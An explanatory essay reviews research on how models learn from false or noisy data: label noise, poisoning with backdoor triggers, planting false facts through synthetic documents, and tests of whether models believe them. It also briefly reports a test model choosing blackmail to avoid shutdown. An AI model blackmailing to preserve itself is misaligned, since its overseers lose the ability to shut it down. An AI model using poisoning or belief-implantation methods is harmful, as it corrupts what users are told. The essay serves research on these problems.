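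In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every image in a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Several kinds of network still learned all or nearly all of these labels. On new photographs they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A larger network learned 95% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

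Neural networks can learn to classify images accurately even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

Both results hold because random labels are sometimes right by chance. In the second experiment, an average of 11 out of every 101 images of a 7 are labelled "7", and 10 have each of the other nine labels. "7" is therefore slightly more common than any other label, so a network lowers its loss by favouring it. During training, the algorithm averages its changes to the weights over a batch of images. The changes due to random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those due to the extra correct labels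 add up. In the first experiment, no label was more common than the others, so the network could lower its loss only by memorising individual images.

A network can also memorise wrong labels while learning the correct general pattern. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every wrong label in the training set, but accuracy on new images declined steadily with the amount of noise instead of collapsing. So a network may have memorised the label "cow" for one image of a horse and still recognise other horses. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. A memorised error of this kind seems to be tied to a single image and to tell us little about how the network classifies others.

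Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if the errors are spread evenly over K categories and the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. At that limit, the right label stops being the most common one. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the experiment with 100 random labels for each correct one, 89.1% of the labels were wrong. The network still needs more correct examples when there is more noise. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

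Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, and the networks still learned well as long as the right label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. The 50 mislabelled horses would therefore do little harm among thousands of correctly labelled ones. But if they were the only horses photographed at dusk, "cow" would be the most common label for a horse at dusk, and a network that could detect dusk would probably learn to call such horses cows.

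### Why comparing two answers misleads

Language models face a similar problem when documents contradict each other. A common test of whether a model favours the truth is to check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that a model with no preference for the truth can easily pass this test.

Suppose a corpus gives the right answer to a problem half the time and one of 12 equally likely wrong answers the other half. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.042. The right answer is then 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are as likely as the right one. Dividing the same errors among more wrong answers would widen this gap and make the model look more truthful, but the total probability of error would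 still be 0.5.

Krestnikov's solution is to add up all the wrong answers and calculate

share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)].

A model that matches frequencies has a share of 50% for any N. Measuring this share requires a list of every possible wrong answer, which is feasible for errors that a program generates but not for most natural text.

### Random errors and false rules

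Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved step by step once correctly and once wrongly. In one corpus the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, for example expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The right answer's share of the probability was:

| Parameters | Random errors, counting all possible wrong answers | Random errors, counting only the one in the corpus | Coherent false rule |
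|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the right answer 9 points more than its frequency in the corpus would justify when the errors were random. Counting only the wrong answer that actually appeared in the corpus would have tripled the apparent preference. Against the coherent rule there was no preference. (The 48.8% is below 50% mostly because the false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get more probability. When the lengths were equal, the share was 49.3%.)

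Small models spread probability over answers that appear nowhere in the corpus, so their low figures do not mean that they preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the right answer a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest, so any preference for right answers in the small models would be hard to detect. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a right solution or a wrong one, the preference was visible at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the right answer 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors on problems they had not seen, and 49.3% to 50.7% against errors that followed a coherent rule.

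The frequency of a coherent error mattered a great deal. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of cases when 80% did. The two-answer comparison is fair here because a single rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

Random errors do less harm than the modest 9-point preference suggests. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will be right if the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and each of 12 wrong ones has 0.042. Random errors, like random labels, spread probability over many wrong answers, so no single one is more probable than the right answer. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved new problems by giving their most probable answer, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%. The two-answer test therefore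 measures a model's preferences poorly, but it does give some indication of how the model will behave.

### Errors a model can predict

One of Krestnikov's false rules does not fit the pattern. It added the same fixed number to the first multiplication in each problem and left the remaining steps correct. The rule was completely consistent, yet the right answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Perhaps the correct remaining steps made a difference, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

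Another experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error it would see. For each problem, a program picked one wrong answer from a list that held 17 or 18 on average, although the versions that relied on one, two or three digits used only about ten of these. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. Krestnikov then measured the right answer's share against the full list in every version. For models with 474 million parameters the results were:

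| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| at random | 54.9% |
| by one digit | 43.4% |
| by the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| by the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| by a calculation with every number in the problem, which the model never learned | 54.8% |

A complicated pattern of errors can do as much damage as a simple rule if the model can learn it. But the model still gave the right answer nearly twice as much probability as the wrong answer indicated by the digit, so the 43.4% does not show that it favored the errors. It may only have become less sure of the right answer.

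Krestnikov originally proposed a more ambitious explanation: a model with limited capacity might favour the truth because true answers are easier to compress. Such a model needs less capacity to store one rule than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If this explanation is right, making the false system more complicated should help the right answer. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two to ten, the right answer won 47%, 79% and 90% of two-answer comparisons, as predicted, but its share of the total probability went from 47.9% to 47.8% to 38.7%. Another test varied the number of constants stored in a single rule from 1 to 64, and the right answer's share at 86 million parameters did not rise there either. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that these experiments demonstrate compression and keeps it only as a possible interpretation.

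Wikipedia paragraphs with swapped names gave a similar result for coherent errors. Krestnikov trained models on half original and half swapped text, much like the mixed corpus in which two interpretations of "Japan" tied. Across the four model sizes, the models assigned a higher probability to the original version of a new paragraph than to the swapped one in 46% to 49% of cases. The figures for random replacement, 70% to 72%, can't be interpreted because each paragraph has a vast number of possible wrong versions. Even paragraphs with a single name had an average of 2,764 wrong versions, and a model trained only on correct text assigned the correct version just 5.6% of the total probability.

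The models therefore did not break the tie. The probabilities of whole paragraphs can't show whether the models had merged the two countries or kept them separate.

### Planted documents

An attacker can choose training errors that do not cancel out, a technique called data poisoning. The poisoned model may misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, or it may give false answers to ordinary questions.

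Most of the striking results about small numbers of poisoned documents concern triggers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The affected models produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. This is a strange habit, but it does not obviously make the models wrong about the world. Nothing in the clean text contradicts the habit, which may be why more clean text did not dilute it.

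In training data, false statements about France's capital are mixed with many true ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained pretrained models on true and false statements about 52 subjects, with plausible errors such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer to 5–9% of the questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and exceeded 55% when at least 90% were. These figures are not comparable with Krestnikov's because the models could already answer many of the questions correctly before the further training. They also can't be used to estimate how many web pages it would take to change a model's answer, since the training text was only about these subjects.

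Fewer false documents may be enough to corrupt what a model learns about specialised subjects, where less correct text competes with them. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical information to a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that might endanger patients. Whether false text reaches a model depends on how developers collect and filter their data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, conclude that false text could reach models through content outsiders post on public web pages, and that estimates of this risk need to account for filtering.

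### Berlin in one kind of question

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the same amount of true text. When asked to complete statements about capitals, the falsely trained models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. The models then played a game in which a simple program showed eight cities, asked seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the city that best fitted the answers. With the falsely trained models, the program picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models.

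Training had therefore established the error firmly in one kind of sentence but only weakly in another. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game still fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and much of the drop came from choosing a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city that fits them all best may be Madrid.

The errors did not fade by themselves. When Tian and Rizoiu trained one model further on text that did not mention the affected countries, it began its answer with the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But in one experiment where false sentences had replaced the true ones, the corrected models got 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never seen the false sentences got 88.4% after the same correction. The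 corrected models rarely picked the false capital, so they apparently scored low because they had lost the ability to answer the game's questions, not because they were still reproducing the falsehood. When the false sentences had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected models got 82.7%.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number as 183, and one gave it as 13, so a developer who checked only for 183 would miss more than half of the false accounts.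 In a follow-up experiment, the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false story whether the training text gave the number as 24 or 183.

### Learning which sources to rely on

The discussion so far has given every document equal weight. A model might do better if it learned more from reliable documents, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that ordinary training can lead a model to do this.

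Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts defined an alias, and others used it in a question and answer, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Every definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions began with the first string. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of the kind that had matched the answers in the first stage.

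How this happens is uncertain. One hypothesis is that the first stage changes the weights so that learning a definition with the reliable string also improves the model's answers to related questions. Measurements of the weight changes partly support this. The effect was small, and the data were artificial. In one test, a third string that the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain.

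Reliability here means agreement with the rest of the training data, which may itself be false. In a variation where each string was a good guide 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. A model could therefore learn the occasional mistakes of a source that is usually right more readily than the truths of a poor source. Such a model would also more readily absorb the mistake in the earlier example, where the careful documents were all wrong about city B. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could support one another and so look reliable.

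Several later tests name sources in the prompt, so they can show how a model weighs sources when it answers but not how it weighed them in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models favour sources with a better reputation when two texts conflict, though their stated preferences often differ from their behaviour. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and gave the source's reliability as 20%, 50% or 90%. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's measured rate of following the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4 changed little. A source's reliability can also vary from claim to claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who identify this as a core limitation of giving a whole source a single rating. They also distinguish misjudging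 a source from judging it correctly but failing to use the judgment.

### False and slanted text in released models

A released chatbot can repeat a false web page because it trained on the page or because it has just found it in a search. In 2020, Amazon's assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu classify this as a failure to choose good sources rather than an effect of training. The case of bixonimania, an invented disease, is harder to classify. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and some chatbots brought it up when users only described symptoms. Copilot was part of the Bing search engine, so it may have found the fake papers through a search.

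The best evidence that web content affects released models through training concerns political slant. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training dataset, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from such material 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text, which suggests that they had trained on it. To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model, on state-coordinated media. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese to political questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

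A state media article can mislead through what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true. Such coverage resembles a coherent error more than a random one, because many outlets repeat the same script. The mistakes that independent newspapers make about a government partly cancel out because they differ, but a mistake repeated in a thousand copies of one press release does not.

As expected, when Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a later test of GPT-5.5 that covered 38 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. This comparison between countries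 is only a correlation. People in countries with less open media may also write more cautiously about politics on their own websites, and a model trained on their text would pick up that caution even if its training data included no articles from state media.

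## When a false answer is a false belief

A model trained on false text may give a false answer because it has a false belief, or only because it has learned to give that answer to that kind of question. To tell these cases apart, researchers need criteria for belief. They have mostly tested such criteria on models they deliberately trained to accept false claims.

### Criteria for belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists hold that a system believes a claim if it stores an internal state with that content and uses it in reasoning. Dispositionalists hold that a system believes a claim if it tends to speak, reason and act as if the claim were true, whatever its internal workings. Interpretationists attribute whichever beliefs make the best overall sense of what a system does.

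The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed four criteria for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief:

- Accuracy: the state marks true claims as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects where the model had a fair chance to learn.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together logically, so a model that marks a sentence as true marks the negation as false.
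- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this for every subject, instead of one kind for geography and another for medicine.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

These criteria suit representationalism best, because they apply to a state inside the model. The accuracy criterion allows for false beliefs, since it measures the state's accuracy over many claims. A truth direction that classifies claims about 99 capitals correctly but gets France's wrong can pass, and the error about France then counts as a false belief. But if the corpus were wrong about nearly everything, no state could pass, and a model trained on it would have no beliefs at all, which seems too strict.

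In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three criteria for whether a model believes an implanted fact, meaning a usually false claim that researchers have trained it to accept. The model should use the fact in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it (generality). It should stand by the fact when challenged or told to think again (robustness). Its activations for the fact should resemble those for things it learned in ordinary training. Dispositionalists and interpretationists will care most about the first two criteria, and representationalists about the third.

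All three compare the implanted fact with the model's ordinary knowledge. They can therefore show that a model treats a falsehood the same way it treats the fact that Paris is in France, but not that it believes either. Someone who thinks language models have no beliefs can accept every result.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, which they sorted into four grades by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. A model's cutoff is the date when its original training data end.

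| Grade | Example | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | nothing in the original data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | basic science or history |

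Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, planned individual documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. For each claim, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Acceptance of the claim typically appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

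They compared this with two methods that take less compute. The first left the weights unchanged and put a persuasive text in the prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights linking a subject to an attribute, such as cake baking to 350°F. AlphaEdit works on short sentences, so they had to split each description into single claims, which puts the method at a disadvantage when the claims make up a story.

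### Using the fact

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on the implanted fact without mentioning it. One model, trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios derived from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require neuroscience courses, the model recommended them and cited the invented research.

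The trained and prompted models applied all but the egregious false facts widely, while the directly edited models mostly did not. The trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original model already tended to favour the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions these events had not happened.

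A model can also bring up a claim it has learned too often. One model trained on false claims about an ALS drug mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. People don't usually mention a new belief every time a related topic comes up. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data, and starting each synthetic document with a fixed label that the model did not have to predict, made such remarks much rarer without greatly weakening the model's acceptance of the claim. So the tendency to mention a subject is at least partly separate from accepting a claim about it.

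Generality alone cannot distinguish belief from going along with an instruction, since the prompted models did about as well as the trained ones.

### Defending the fact

Challenging the models distinguished the two methods much better. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, and gave another model the same story in its prompt. They then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The trained model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that voters had rejected it.

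The researchers also showed each model a false account of the vote, told it that another model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked it to find the error. The trained model questioned a minor point, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked in court, then confirmed that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately identified the false result. Most of the other facts produced the same pattern, again except the egregious ones. Trained models also generally defended the false claims through four rounds of debate against Claude, and often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong.

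More reasoning made little difference. When a version of Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, spent up to about 1,200 tokens examining a claim critically, its acceptance of the claim did not consistently fall. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models were no more resistant to implanted facts than smaller ones, in model families from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward a model for questioning its own factual beliefs.

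Arguments had failed to change the trained models' answers, but the models accepted the false claim much less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of what had really happened. The claim could still count as a belief, since a sensible person also gives way to a good source after resisting a bare assertion. However, when the search returned the false account, the original model was swayed about as easily. The models seem to defer to whatever a search returns, so giving up a claim after a search is little evidence of how firmly they had held it.

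### Comparing the activations

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 ordinary statements and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when a probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. This tests a small part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement. Training on documents usually produced this result, except for the most egregious facts.

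Prompting also produced this probe result, but the prompted models gave up their claims under mild pressure, so the result is not enough to show belief. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true for the conversation.

In a second, stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts the model had learned in ordinary training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents. It identified most of the false ones, but missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

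The model may still have believed the facts that the probe caught. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features, only some of the features concerned falsehood. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly have detected that the documents had presented a claim as astonishing. A model could represent that and still believe the claim, just as people can remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it.

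### Pretending

A model might give false answers everywhere and still only be playing a part, as a chat model can when it continues the text of an unreliable persona. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the original model to pretend that the false claim was true. It did so convincingly in reply to ordinary questions, but accepted the claim less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm, since a model that is only pretending has a reason to stop there, but one that believes the claim sees no danger in stating it. On subtle facts and on events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the model trained on the claim.

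A model might pretend to believe false facts more persistently if it knew what the researchers were doing. To test this, the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a published account of synthetic document finetuning, then implanted the false facts. The model accepted them as readily as it had without the extra training.

They also put disclaimers in the training documents. A short one at the top said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one listed which claims were false. Both weakened the model's acceptance of the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The model could understand the disclaimers, since it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

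The loss function may explain this. A document about the Kansas amendment describes the amendment's passage with or without a warning at the top, so storing the story helps the model predict the text in both cases. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known real ones made no difference either. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model did make more use of definitions marked with a reliable string, but that string had always marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training data, whereas well-known names appear in both true and false text.

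The researchers did prevent the model from accepting the claims by training it on conversations that began by stating that the facts were false and instructing it to pretend otherwise. When they removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says in its usual character. If so, models can learn to play a role from false text, but only when clearly instructed to do so, not when merely warned that the text is false.

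### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model for every false fact is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, then tested it on new facts. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the prompt had supplied it.

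On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A 27-billion-parameter model trained in the same way acted on the supplied fact about 90% of the time, but its success rate stayed at or below 20% because it usually named the prompt as its source. It was apparently following the prompt without believing the fact.

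Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the smaller model privately registered the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would tend to produce at the output. They counted how many of the ten strongest words expressed falsehood, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", just after the model had read the supplied claim:

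| Model | Claim supplied | Words of falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | a different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the slot | a new false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept facts in the slot | a true fact | 0.010 |

The two middle rows are the most informative. A model trained on documents about one false claim stopped registering that claim as false, but still registered others as false. This suggests that the training changed how the model assessed that claim, rather than just removing its ability to object to falsehoods.

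The last two rows are less convincing. Training on the slot also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become somewhat less likely to object to false statements in general. The count also did not predict which false facts the model would keep asserting when challenged. After two rebuttals from a user, it still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but the correlation across facts between this rate and the count was only 0.03.

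Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage that rewarded the model for acting on the supplied fact without mentioning the prompt. The share of facts it still defended rose to 55%. They warn that this stage may only have taught the model to stop naming its source, since the reward was nearly the same as their measure of belief. They also do not claim that their models believe statements in the slot about their own situation. In one test, the larger model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Stating in the slot that the situation was real made no clear difference to how often it chose blackmail.

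### Real and invented things

Implanting a false fact can also change a model's judgements about things that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger had models complete the answer to "Is … real or fictional?" for 24 real things and 24 that they or other researchers had made up. They matched the things by type, pairing the mineral olivine with "orrenite", for instance, and the Irrawaddy River with the "Ondari River". They then measured reality separation, which is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model cannot tell them apart.

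| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained to accept facts in the slot | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The last row is an average over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. The whole loss came from these models accepting invented things, not from doubting real ones, although on average they still leaned towards "fictional" for the invented things. With well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

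A likely reason is that the synthetic documents describe invented people, studies and institutes as confidently as real ones, so a model can learn from them that unfamiliar names usually belong to real things. This matters for the criteria because researchers who implant a falsehood tend to describe the result as the old model plus one new belief, and test only that belief. If training has also made the model more generally credulous, some of its new false answers on the subject may come from that credulity rather than from the implanted belief.

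### Guess the Capital

The models with implanted facts learned them from thousands of varied documents. Tian and Rizoiu used much simpler text. Their models nearly always preferred the false capital in direct tests but seldom picked it in the game Guess the Capital.

The game works like an error-correcting code. The program gives each of the eight cities a different string of seven zeros and ones, chosen so that any two strings differ in exactly four positions. The first question lists the four cities with a 1 in the first position and asks whether, for example, the capital of France is among them. The other six questions do the same for the other positions. The model's seven answers form another string, and the program picks the city whose string is closest to it, so a single stray answer doesn't change the result. If the false capital is Berlin, only four questions distinguish it from Paris,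 and the program can pick Berlin over Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin's string on at least three of those four, or on two if the tie-break favors Berlin.

Part of the gap therefore comes from the rules, which hide a weak leaning. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest falsely trained model sided with the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 26.9–28.6% for truthfully trained models. If its answers were independent, it would side with the false capital on at least three of four questions with probability

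4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21,

and the truthfully trained models would do so with a probability of 0.06 to 0.07. The false capital actually won 21.3% and 6.9% of the games. The close match is partly luck, because ties and third cities also matter, but it suggests that the answers were more like separate guesses with a slight bias than like the consistent answers of someone who thinks the capital is Berlin.

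The rules do not explain the larger drop, from 100% on direct tests to 42.4% on a single question. Poor play by small models does not fully explain it either. After truthful training, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters picked the true capital in 99.4% of games. After false training, it preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests but still picked the true one in 96.1% of games. It evidently still had the information that Paris is the capital and kept using it in the games.

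The true sentences left in the corpus don't seem to explain why the false ones had little effect on the games. For the two smallest models, each false capital appeared in 1,000 sentences and the true one in 465. When Tian and Rizoiu removed the true sentences, the false training still moved few choices from the true capital to the false one. In a single run for each model, the shift exceeded the ordinary disagreement between two truthfully trained models by 4.2 percentage points for one and 1.5 for the other.

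A more promising explanation is the text's lack of variety, since the 1,000 sentences followed only five patterns. Slocum and colleagues found that, when asked directly, a model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description repeated the false claim about as readily as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but it used the claim much less in estimates and in reasoning about consequences. The models in the game may similarly have learned only how to finish a few kinds of sentence.

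Such an association can still mislead a model once it has produced the false name. Tian and Rizoiu asked three falsely trained models questions such as what currency people use in a country's capital. The models gave the answer that fitted the false city to only 1 of 231 questions when they answered directly, but to 63 when they had to name the capital first. For example, a model that had learned to name Beijing as Spain's capital might answer "the euro" if asked only for the currency, but "Beijing, the yuan" if asked for both. The second answer looks like reasoning from a false belief, but the model could equally be reasoning from the words it has just written, as it would from words a user had typed.

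### When the story outlasts the number

In the capitals experiment, a model could give the false answer without applying it. In the bushfire experiment, models did nearly the opposite, losing part of the false claim but still making the mistakes that followed from it. The Facebook posts inflated the number from 24 to 183 and reported arrests for arson instead of charges over deliberately lit fires.

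Tian and Rizoiu separated the two errors by writing passages that combined either number with either wording. Models whose passages mentioned arson arrests reported such arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Models whose passages mentioned charges instead never reported arson arrests. The number 183 appeared only in answers from models whose passages contained it. The models could therefore learn either part of the falsehood without the other.

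They also asked models trained on the original posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true number, 24, is above neither. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies gave 183, and 78 of the 96 comparisons were wrong. By the end, most of the early answers of 183 had changed to 133. Only 3 replies gave 183, but 86 comparisons were wrong.

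The posts explain only part of the error in the comparisons, because models trained on unrelated text also got 68 of the 96 wrong, often by answering 133. This weakens the case that the models trained on the posts forgot the exact number but kept a vaguer belief that it was large, as people can believe that a city has a big population without knowing the figure. The case for a lasting belief is better for the arrests, which models trained on unrelated text reported in only 1 of 36 accounts of the fires. But the three models trained on the posts varied widely, reporting arrests in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 accounts each.

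### Degrees of belief

Perhaps these models only half believe what they learned. Several results fit the idea that belief comes in degrees. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted well how fully it accepted the claim after training, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. Claims that start out more credible need less evidence, as one would expect if models believe things to different degrees.

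A simple test can miss such changes. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their two smallest models on 500 false sentences per country instead of 1,000, each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. An auditor would have passed those answers. But in the smallest model, the true capital's advantage in these cases had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million per token to about 1.2. That model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, 26 of which involved these cases.

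A single degree of confidence cannot explain every result, though. Someone who is 90% confident that Berlin is the capital of France should favour Berlin in both a guessing game and a quiz. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model strongly favoured the false capital in one and the true capital in the other.

### Divided beliefs

The gravity experiment raises the same problem. Under Newton's law, the gravitational pull between two objects falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles, and under an inverse-cube law it would fall to an eighth. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

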